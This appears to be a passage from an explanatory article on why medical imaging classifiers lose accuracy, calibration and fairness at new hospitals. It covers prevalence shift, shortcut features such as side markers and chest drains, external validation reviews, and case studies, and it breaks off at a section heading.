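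Case mix can also make a model look better than it is. Lasko and colleagues point out that performance can improve at a new site with more easy cases, and that an unscrupulous tester could exploit this by filling a test set with them. Easy healthy cases work just as well, since they raise specificity. Such bias can also be unintentional. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that companies' own datasets may contain more obvious disease on X-ray than a screening programme would encounter.

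A screening programme often has both a lower prevalence and milder disease than a hospital. With a prevalence of 2% and a sensitivity of 0.78, the positive predictive value is about 14%, close to the 16% in the earlier example. But the classifier now misses about 4 of the 20 people with the disease instead of 2. The log-odds correction would not reveal this, because it assumes that the disease looks the same in both settings.

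### Why the causal direction matters

If a disease causes the image, a reasonable starting assumption is that P(X | Y) is the same across clinics, because a tumour of a given kind should look much the same whether tumours are common or rare in the area. The assumption is much less reasonable if the label is somebody's reading of the image.

Suppose that radiologists everywhere label half of all X-rays with a certain faint shadow as positive. A new clinic has far fewer X-rays with shadows of any kind, so the share of positive labels drops from 20% to 2%. The right score for an X-ray with the faint shadow is still 0.5, since P(Y | X) has not changed, but the log-odds correction would reduce it to 0.075. If the label instead recorded a disease that causes the image, the same drop would make 0.075 the right score. The clinic sees the same drop in both cases, so it has to know where the labels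 came from to choose the right score.

Two classifiers trained on the same photographs of skin can thus need different corrections if one learned from biopsy results and the other from dermatologists' opinions. Labels from radiology reports are harder to categorize. The radiologist writes the report after looking at the image, which suggests that the image determines the label, but Castro and colleagues note that the conclusion may also depend on blood tests or other results. CheXNet's pneumonia labels came from reports, so neither correction is clearly valid for them. Castro and colleagues do not think there is always a single correct answer, and ask researchers to state their causal assumptions so that others can challenge them.

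When P(Y | X) is stable, a flexible model may need no correction. A model too simple to fit every kind of patient may do better if developers retrain it with weights of p_new(x) / p_old(x), which give more influence to training cases that resemble the new clinic's patients. These weights cannot correct for a change in P(Y | X). *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* tested this kind of weighting on models that use health records and found that it did little to help them transfer between hospitals. One plausible explanation is that the hospitals differed in more than P(X).

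### Why shifts arrive together

Clinics rarely differ in only one factor. A research hospital may well have newer scanners, more patients with severe disease and more specialists to label the images, all because it is a research hospital. Castro and colleagues give the example of a prostate MRI dataset from a research project with a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner and mostly younger patients. Moving from that dataset to an ordinary clinic with a 1.5-tesla scanner and older patients would involve both an acquisition shift and a population shift. During training, this combination may also lead the model to treat image quality as a predictor of cancer.

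Existing pairs of datasets also differ in several ways at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) uses one dataset of skin images from clinics in the United States and another from Australia and New Zealand. The cameras, patient demographics, disease prevalence and season all differed, so any of them could cause a drop in performance on the second dataset. Similarly, the large gap in the rate of pneumonia labels between NIH and Mount Sinai in Zech and colleagues' study could partly reflect differences in how the labels were produced, as well as in how many patients had pneumonia.

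How cases are selected also makes datasets differ, even when they come from the same population. Doctors refer patients for biopsy only if a skin lesion looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels contains few ordinary moles. Castro and colleagues treat selection by anatomical appearance as similar to population shift, selection by image quality as similar to acquisition shift, and selection by diagnosis as a prevalence shift. If selection depends on both the image and the diagnosis, it can create an association between them that does not exist among patients in general, which is harder to correct.

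Lasko and colleagues trace the problem to the first computer models of diagnosis. Homer Warner's 1961 model, which estimated disease from symptoms, failed on data from elsewhere. Two decades later, Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnostic program built on data from one place would ever work in others, because surveys had found such large differences in how often diseases occurred and how they presented.

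A classifier can fail at a new clinic for experimental reasons, which a careful developer can avoid, or for inherent ones. The experimental causes are overfitting, information that leaks into the training data, variables with different definitions at the new site, and using a model to answer a question it was not trained to answer. In an example of the last cause, researchers in 1997 trained a model to predict whether pneumonia patients would survive with normal hospital care, but wanted to know who could safely go home. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. A model that rated them as low-risk was therefore correct for that hospital's patients, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide whom to send home.

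One inherent cause is a difference in disease prevalence. Lasko and colleagues argue that this reflects differences in how common the disease's causes are, such as diet, genetics and exposure to drugs. A shift in prevalence alone is therefore less likely than it sounds, because a different cause may produce a different subtype of the disease with a different appearance. Hospitals also differ in which tests they order, when they order them and how they record the results, and a powerful model can learn from the traces of those decisions. Removing everything that varies between sites could discard much of the useful information, so Lasko and colleagues propose training one model at each site to infer the patient's underlying condition from local data, and a second, shared model to make the diagnosis from that condition. As early support, they cite a retinal scan system whose referral errors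 on a new type of scanner fell from 46% to 3% after its developers retrained only the part that identifies tissue layers. They know of no experiment that measures how much of the problem comes from experimental causes and how much from inherent ones.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, sort shifts by what hospital staff might notice: changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. These categories do not match the factors of P(X, Y) one to one. A new scanner mostly changes P(X | Z). A move from a specialist hospital to a community clinic can change P(Z), P(Y) and P(Z | Y) together. Changes in behaviour can affect almost any of these factors. If doctors draw on the skin around a lesion before photographing it, the image changes although the lesion does not. News of a celebrity's diagnosis can change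 the case mix by bringing in patients with few or no symptoms.

Behaviour can also make an annotation shift look like a prevalence shift. In a supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults around the time the country adopted new diagnostic codes. The recorded prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20%. A hospital that put the new figures into the log-odds formula would have changed its risk estimates even though patients' actual risks were the same.

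A single event can also change several factors quickly. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used Epic program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because it was giving false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the false alerts to changes in the hospital's patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Because that relationship had changed, correcting for prevalence would not have been enough.

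## Why a model can pass internal tests and fail elsewhere

A change of scanner or patients harms some models more than others, depending on which image features they use. An internal test reveals little about which features those are. Two models with the same AUC at the training hospital may use different features, and perhaps only one of them will work at another clinic.

### How training rewards shortcuts

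The loss measures only how well a model's scores match the labels, so any feature that improves the match will lower the loss, even if it has nothing to do with disease. Suppose half of the training patients have pneumonia, and a certain lung shadow appears in 80% of them and in 20% of the others. A metal tag, which staff place beside patients they X-ray in bed, appears at the same two rates, independently of the shadow within each group. A model that uses only the shadow has an AUC of 0.80. Using both features raises the AUC to about 0.90, so training favours a model that uses both.

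Holding back images does not prevent the model from relying on the tag. The tag predicts pneumonia in the validation set too, so the developer keeps a version of the model that uses it, and the AUC is also higher on the test set. The model has not overfitted, because it performs that well on new patients from the same hospital.

At a second clinic, half of the patients with pneumonia and half of those without it have a tag. The AUC of the two-feature model falls to about 0.73 there, while the shadow-only model stays at 0.80. At a third clinic, nobody has a tag. The two-feature model ranks patients by the shadow alone and has an AUC of 0.80, but its scores are too low. During training, a patient with both features had odds of 16 to 1 of having pneumonia, and a patient with only the shadow had even odds. Without tags, no patient scores above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 would miss every case.

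### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues looked for this problem in 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
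|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons, models performed significantly worse at the outside hospital than in internal tests. The exceptions were the two single-hospital models at Indiana, where only 39 images were labeled as pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

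The pooled model has an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals together, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each alone. The joint AUC can be higher because it also compares patients with pneumonia at one hospital to patients without it at the other. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the joint test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A program that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would order 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of the pairs correctly. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital and count as ties, worth half each, which brings the AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program and got 0.861.

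To use this information, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. The group trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. The metal tokens that mark a patient's left or right side were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have prevented the network from recognising the hospital. When the group divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them could each be used to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

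These results show that a model could use the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether it would, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
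| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Internal performance improved as the gap in prevalence widened, but none of the improvement carried over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the models used the hospital to predict pneumonia, but weaker evidence that doing so made them worse at Indiana, where the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. In the earlier comparison, the pooled model had the largest drop at Indiana but also the highest AUC there. A large drop can therefore mean that the internal score was inflated, so a hospital choosing between models should look at the external AUC as well as the drop.

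### Whether the hospital is a legitimate clue

One could object that the hospital is real evidence about the patient. Pneumonia labels were 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, so a good estimate of risk should be higher for a patient there. In a 2021 article by the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, the researcher Alex DeGrave similarly says that a model that infers disease partly from a patient's age is "not wrong per se", but that doctors would not expect this and could not see it happening.

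However, knowing the hospital does little to distinguish between patients within it. At Mount Sinai, the pooled model's AUC was 0.805, compared with 0.802 for the model trained only there. At NIH, the corresponding AUCs were 0.733 and 0.750. The rise to 0.931 came almost entirely from comparing patients across hospitals, which a doctor rarely needs to do. A clinic that knows its own prevalence can also adjust the scores directly. Some of the hospital's predictive value may come from labelling rather than disease, because the software used for Mount Sinai counted a report as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

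Clues within a hospital are harder to dismiss. Knowing the department helps to rank patients at Mount Sinai, because pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A network identified which of the two departments a portable X-ray came from without an error in 6,254 test images. The departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. But the doctor already knows where the patient is, and may count the same evidence twice if the model's score includes it too. The clue would also mislead the model if the hospital moved the scanners.

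### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Hospital and label were strongly associated in Zech and colleagues' pooled data. In many early COVID-19 datasets, an image's source almost completely determined its label, because researchers took the positive X-rays from one collection and the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this "worst-case confounding" in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. A model that recognised only the source of an image would have an AUC of almost 1 on internal tests.

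The researchers recreated the usual design with 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic and 408 X-rays collected from scientific articles and websites, 312 of them from patients with COVID-19. They built a second dataset that they expected to be less vulnerable because all its images came from one region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative images from a single hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals.

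The models that DeGrave and colleagues trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on the Spanish ones. The models trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. The first group lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second about 60%, so taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

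A drop like this could have other causes. Simpler models had gaps that were no smaller, so the drop does not seem to come from large networks learning more elaborate coincidences than small ones. The labels may also differ in meaning. The images from articles were probably chosen because they show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if the test was positive and a radiologist had noted possible signs of COVID-19. The AUC still fell from 0.973 internally to 0.74 externally.

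They then looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the image edges and the diaphragm. Saliency maps don't show how a model uses a region, so the group also trained networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed lung density, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they often changed the markers and borders too.

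The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. In one pair, the group swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log-odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but the probability remained very high. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the log-odds by about 6.5, although the probability stayed below 1%. The models therefore used the markers and the patient's position along with other features.

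An external test can miss a shortcut if both datasets contain it. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to identify a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, and these networks had an AUC of at least 0.94 on every dataset. If COVID-19 patients at both sites were more often men, or were more often X-rayed from the same direction, a model could use sex or beam direction to predict COVID-19 and still pass. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external performance came from shortcuts.

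*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests datasets instead of finished models. It trained networks that could detect only one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness, and checked whether they could separate positive from negative images. They could in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. That is encouraging, but a clean result covers only the kinds of shortcut for which somebody has built a detector. Worst-case confounding is also hard to correct afterwards, because a method that removes all traces of the source would remove the label too. Such methods can help when confounding is less extreme, as *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs (2020)* found for the direction of the X-ray beam.

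### Equally good models that diverge

In the example with the shadow and the tag, a model that used only the tag would also have had an internal AUC of 0.80, so the internal test cannot distinguish it from the model that uses only the shadow. At the clinic where half of all patients have a tag, the tag model's AUC would drop to 0.50. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

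Which of these models a developer gets can depend on chance, because training usually starts from random values and uses the images in random order. D'Amour and colleagues trained classifiers of diabetic eye disease that differed only in this randomness. The classifiers performed about equally well on images from camera types in the training data, but their results varied more on a camera type missing from that data.

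According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models partly for this reason. Consistent with underspecification, the AUC varied more externally than internally across repeated runs on the first dataset, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.006. Underspecification doesn't explain all of that difference, because an AUC near 1 has little room to vary and the team also changed the data split between runs. Still, an external test of one model is weak evidence about another trained by the same procedure, so a developer who retrains a model should repeat the test.

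### Patients hidden in the average

A single label can cover groups of patients on which a model performs very differently. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, and pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is a well-known example. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays with the label come from patients already diagnosed and treated. The drain is easy to see, and a network can learn to detect it instead of the collapsed lung.

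*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the NIH images and measured an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. In that paper's own NIH test set, 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images (63%) have a drain. If both AUCs use the same negative images, the overall AUC for that mix would be about 0.88. This single figure would hide poor performance on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found lower performance on both the NIH collection and CheXpert, another set of chest X-rays, after excluding images with drains.

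Few patients in an emergency department have a drain yet, so such a model's AUC there would be close to 0.77. Testing at another hospital may not reveal this, because its archive will also include patients with drains. Reporting results separately for patients with and without drains would reveal it, but someone must first suspect that drains matter and label them.

### Fragile features

A model can also fail because it uses real but fragile information. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, studied patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels. People generally cannot interpret these patterns. They are not necessarily shortcuts, since a fine texture might reflect the disease but disappear when the image is slightly blurred.

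To test whether such patterns are enough for a diagnosis, the group took images that a trained network classified correctly and picked a random class for each. They changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, just enough to make the network choose that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new dataset would look like the old one with random labels. A second network trained on it could learn only from the fragile patterns. Yet on ordinary test images, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 81.6% for pneumonia, where chance is 50%, and 59.2% for types of tissue on slides, where chance is 11%.

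They also trained networks to keep the same answer under these small changes, which makes them less likely to rely on fragile patterns. On the tissue slides, this training lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% on ordinary test images but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on images with blur, noise and similar damage. On retinal scans, it lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 72.6% on ordinary images and raised it from 27.7% to 60.9% on damaged ones. The exception was chest X-rays for pneumonia, where the standard network did better even on damaged images.

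On most of these tasks, the model with the best internal result was not the most robust to changes in the images. But the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the changes were artificial. Mouton and colleagues did not test images from a different hospital, and they acknowledge that training on damaged images might have narrowed the difference. It is therefore unclear how much of the usual drop in performance at a new clinic comes from reliance on fragile patterns.

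### Shortcuts inside a newer model

Newer medical models are often trained on both images and written reports, and on data from several hospitals, which might be expected to make them less dependent on the quirks of one dataset. Pedersen and colleagues examined one such model, MedCLIP. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 simple classifiers, called linear probes, at successive depths. Each probe predicts the diagnosis from the information available at its depth, so a sudden rise in confidence from one probe to the next suggests that useful information has appeared there.

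Boland and colleagues had earlier added artificial shortcuts to images. Noise spread over the whole image affected the early layers, and a small red square affected the late ones. Pedersen and colleagues expected real scanner differences to behave like the noise and chest drains like the square. For pneumothorax in the NIH images, confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of the 16 blocks and then rose sharply for positive images. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, it rose at the third block. The PadChest images came from two makes of scanner, and pneumothorax was nearly eight times as common with one as with the other in the training set, so the scanner was a useful clue.

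The authors interpret these patterns as signs of shortcuts, but other explanations are possible. Confidence rose late for positive NIH images both with and without drains, so the late layers may have been recognising the collapsed lung. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. For the PadChest result, one of the scanners had only four positive test images, and its images also carried an "R" marker that the model could have used instead. The drain labels are also unreliable. The authors inspected five images that software had labelled as having no drain and found drains in three. The evidence of poor calibration is stronger, since the final probes were miscalibrated to some degree on all three tasks despite overall AUCs between 0.839 and 0.905.

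### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose a COVID-19 model is accurate at a hospital even though it partly relies on the space above patients' shoulders. According to the philosophical theory of reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so the hospital may be justified in believing the model's answers. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that trust also requires users to be in a position to know that the answers are correct.

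Vandenburgh compares the model to a stopped clock. Someone who looks at it when it happens to show the right time has a true and reasonable belief about the time, but does not know it. Another comparison is a court case about a bus crash in a city where one company runs 80% of the buses. Blaming that company would probably be right, but the percentage has no direct connection to this crash, and most people would want a witness before punishing anyone. He adopts a "safety" condition from the theory of knowledge, which requires that a belief could not easily have been wrong. A diagnosis that would have changed if the patient had stood slightly lower fails this condition even when it is correct.

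Reliabilists can reply that a strange feature matters only if it causes errors, and that nobody fully understands how these networks use the features that a saliency map highlights. Doctors also act on statistical evidence, for example when they offer screening to everyone above a certain age. This reply is fairly convincing if the model is used only at one hospital that regularly checks its results.

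The case for preferring Vandenburgh's condition to reliabilism is less convincing when a model is moved to a new setting. His condition covers situations similar to the actual one, much as Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness covers every setting in a stated domain. A reliabilist who insists on accuracy in all those settings would run the same tests as Vandenburgh and reject most of the same models. A reliabilist can also reject a model that relies on chest drains, which show that a patient has already been treated, by measuring its accuracy on patients who have not yet had treatment. This extra test matters because, as Zech and colleagues point out, a model can use a common medical practice as a shortcut, generalise well, and still be of little clinical use.

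Vandenburgh and reliabilists disagree about a model whose shortcut has held for every relevant patient group at every clinic tested so far. Vandenburgh would still not trust the model if a small change in practice could make it wrong. A reliabilist would use it and keep checking it, which is reasonable only if the clinic would notice a failure before many patients were harmed.

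## What happened when models met new hospitals and patients

Most diagnostic classifiers do worse at a new hospital than in internal tests, but for many the drop is small. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the internal and external performance of 86 algorithms. External performance was lower for 70 of them (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it was lower by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

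### Reviews of external validation

The 81% figure includes every decline, however small. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a news report on the review, gives the full spread of changes in AUC.

| Change at external validation | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 | 1.1% |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 | 3.5% |
| Less than 0.05 either way | 40 | 46.5% |
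| Drop of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24.4% |
| Drop of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24.4% |

Of the 70 declines, 28 were smaller than 0.05. The external datasets were much smaller than the development datasets, so some of these declines could easily be due to chance. But chance alone would produce about as many large rises as large drops, and there were 42 large drops and only 4 large rises. The typical loss is therefore real but modest. Just under half of the algorithms lost 0.05 or more, so the median loss was below 0.05.

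Yu and colleagues searched PubMed for peer-reviewed papers published between January 2015 and April 2021. They kept the 83 that applied deep learning to images alone and reported an external test. Nearly half of the algorithms were for the chest, and only three studies collected any of their data prospectively instead of taking it from an archive. The review leaves out the many models that nobody tested elsewhere. A later review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), screened 318 records and rejected 211 because they had no external validation.

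Publication bias, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a possibility, could make the average drop look too large or too small, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Suppose several groups build classifiers with a true AUC of 0.90 at every hospital, and their internal results vary by chance between 0.85 and 0.95. If journals accept only results of 0.92 or more, the published models will average about 0.93 internally and 0.90 externally, a drop of 0.03 without any distribution shift. But a developer whose model fails badly at a second hospital may never publish the result, which makes the average drop look too small.

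Yu and colleagues warn that a higher score in external validation may come from leaked data or an unrepresentative test set. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, gives the example of a public breast ultrasound dataset that contained very straightforward cases.

Other reviews also find modest average losses. *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019, of which 77 allowed a direct comparison of internal and external performance. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% rise to a 44% fall. That average mixes different measures, including scores for outlining organs, so it isn't an average drop in AUC. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a pooled AUC of 0.93 for internal tests and 0.90 for external ones. But these figures come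 from different sets of studies, so the gap could reflect different models or easier tasks.

Suleman and colleagues searched for newer studies, from January 2022 to June 2025, and found only six on CT or MRI that met their criteria.

| Task | Internal result | External result |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza, chest CT | AUC 0.91 | AUC 0.90 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.91 |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, brain MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.933 |
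| Nasopharynx, MRI | AUC 0.92 | AUC 0.88 |
| Bone metastases, CT | Accuracy 92.3% | Accuracy 91.1% |
| Neck fractures, CT | Specificity 94% | Specificity 70% |

The median drop in AUC is about 0.03, smaller than many of the drops in the older review, but six studies are too few to show that models have improved. The review of these six studies also needs careful reading, because it describes the nasopharynx study's task as detecting prostate cancer. It also claims that external performance was consistently lower, although specificity rose in two of the studies.

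The most serious change in the table is the neck fracture model's increase in false alarms, which isn't apparent from the AUC column. Among every 50 patients without a fracture, the model would give about 15 false alarms at the new site instead of 3, though its sensitivity was almost the same in both tests (85% and 86%).

### Tumour tissue from five hospitals

Camelyon17-WILDS, a benchmark for detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, has long been a standard example of models performing much worse at new hospitals. Results from 2026 suggest that much of this drop in performance depended on how researchers trained the models.

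In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues built the benchmark from 50 tissue slides, ten from each of five hospitals. They cut the slides into 455,954 small patches, and the classifier has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data. Of the other two, they chose the one whose patches looked most unusual for the final test. Half of the patches in each set have tumour tissue at the centre, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

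Researchers trained a 121-layer network ten times with different random starting values. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and slightly different settings.

| Accuracy | Training hospitals | First unseen hospital | Second unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* | 96.6% | 78.7% | 67.3% |

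The two unseen hospitals gave very different results, so a developer who tested at only one would have had a poor idea of what to expect at the other. Koh and colleagues used labels from the first hospital to decide when to stop training, so it was not entirely unseen. At the second hospital, results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting values, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

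Most of the drop in accuracy at the second hospital probably came from the shift, rather than from its slides being harder to classify. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and testing on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, and a single slide could not have helped so much if the tissue were inherently difficult. They attribute the differences between the hospitals mainly to staining.

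The 23-point gap is still a poor guide to what usually happens. Koh and colleagues selected datasets for their large performance drops and left out others where a real shift did little harm. On their main leaderboard, developers also can't vary the colours of training images or start from a pretrained network, though they would normally consider both. The 93.2% comes from patches on the same 30 slides as the training patches, so it may overstate performance on new patients at the training hospitals.

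Many developers of pathology software now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images, usually without diagnoses. They leave it unchanged and train only a small classifier on the features it extracts. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) tested eight foundation models this way on the same five hospitals, training the classifier at one hospital and testing it at another for all 20 ordered pairs. The average AUC at the new hospital ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general model for images and text, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model.

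A high AUC doesn't guarantee that the old operating threshold will work. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found this at the benchmark's second unseen hospital, comparing five classifiers at a threshold of 0.5. Three used features from Phikon, a foundation model trained on about 40 million tissue images, and two learned directly from the patches. Two of the Phikon classifiers were Gaussian processes, statistical models that give similar scores to patches with similar features.

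| Classifier | Accuracy | AUC | Tumour patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon with Gaussian process, new method | 97.3% | 0.992 | 3.1% |
| Phikon with Gaussian process, standard method | 84.8% | 0.994 | 30.4% |
| Phikon with small neural network | 81.1% | 0.956 | 37.7% |
| U-Net, trained from scratch | 81.7% | 0.893 | 21.7% |
| Vision transformer, trained from scratch | 54.8% | 0.651 | 79.8% |

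The two Gaussian processes ranked the patches almost equally well, but the standard one missed nearly ten times as many tumours. Since half of the patches contain tumour, its accuracy of 84.8% implies that it gave almost no false alarms. Its threshold was far too high for that hospital, and a lower one would have caught most of the missed tumours. But the hospital would need some confirmed diagnoses to discover this.

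The new method's 97.3% accuracy is impressive for a hospital where earlier networks scored about 70%. Zheng and colleagues did not report its accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals, so the size of any drop is unknown. They also ran each neural network only once, and the two Gaussian processes differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show why the new one did better. The small neural network's result shows that foundation features alone were not enough.

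Koyun's figures also suggest that calibration depends on the receiving hospital. The average calibration error varied about twice as much between test hospitals as between training hospitals, with standard deviations of 0.043 and 0.020. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.008 in both groups.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

A clinic has to produce its own usable images, whereas the patches in a benchmark have already passed a quality check. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied a Google system at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the eyes of patients with diabetes, and the software checked the photographs for damage to the retina. It was designed to reject photographs too poor to grade, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%.

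Poor lighting was one reason photographs were rejected, since many of the clinics had no room they could darken. Patients with rejected photographs were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and time off work. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, but the sensitivity figure then covers only the images the software accepts. Suppose the software accepts 79% of photographs and detects 90% of the disease in them, and disease is equally common in the photographs it rejects. It then finds only 0.79 × 0.90, or 71%, of all cases by itself. Patients whose photographs are rejected depend on the referral. Koh and colleagues cite the Thai study as evidence that a change of site lowers accuracy, but its main findings concern rejected images and the clinics' working conditions, so it does not show how often the software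 was wrong.

Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) later measured accuracy in use among 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who reviewed the images. The classifier could therefore recognise the disease in Thai patients, despite the early trouble with images.

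### Fairness at a second hospital

A model can keep a good overall AUC at a new hospital and still perform worse for some groups of patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, using six collections of chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 models on one collection, MIMIC-CXR, to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any finding. They then tested the models on the other five collections.

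For the three diseases, the fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the share of diseased patients whom the model misses. For "no finding", it is the difference in the share of sick patients whom the model calls healthy. The researchers compared patients by age, race, sex, and sex and race combined, which gives 16 combinations of task and patient trait.

In all 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, models with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUC on the other collections. This supports the usual assumption that models keep their ranking, at least for overall performance. Fairness was less predictable. In 5 combinations, models with smaller fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation ranged from 0.98 or higher for fluid around the lungs and age to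 −0.50 or lower for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

Yang and colleagues took a "no finding" model from CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, it wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. On MIMIC-CXR, the error rate was 0.8 points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. A hospital that had seen only the CheXpert results would have had no reason to expect this gap.

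Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so the eight combinations that involve it depend on a single external collection. The correlations describe whole families of models. They indicate that choosing the fairest model at one hospital is an unreliable way to get a fair one elsewhere, but not that every fair model becomes unfair when used at another hospital. On average, models chosen because their internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics had smaller gaps on the external collections than models chosen for having the smallest gaps on MIMIC-CXR.

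### Older and younger patients

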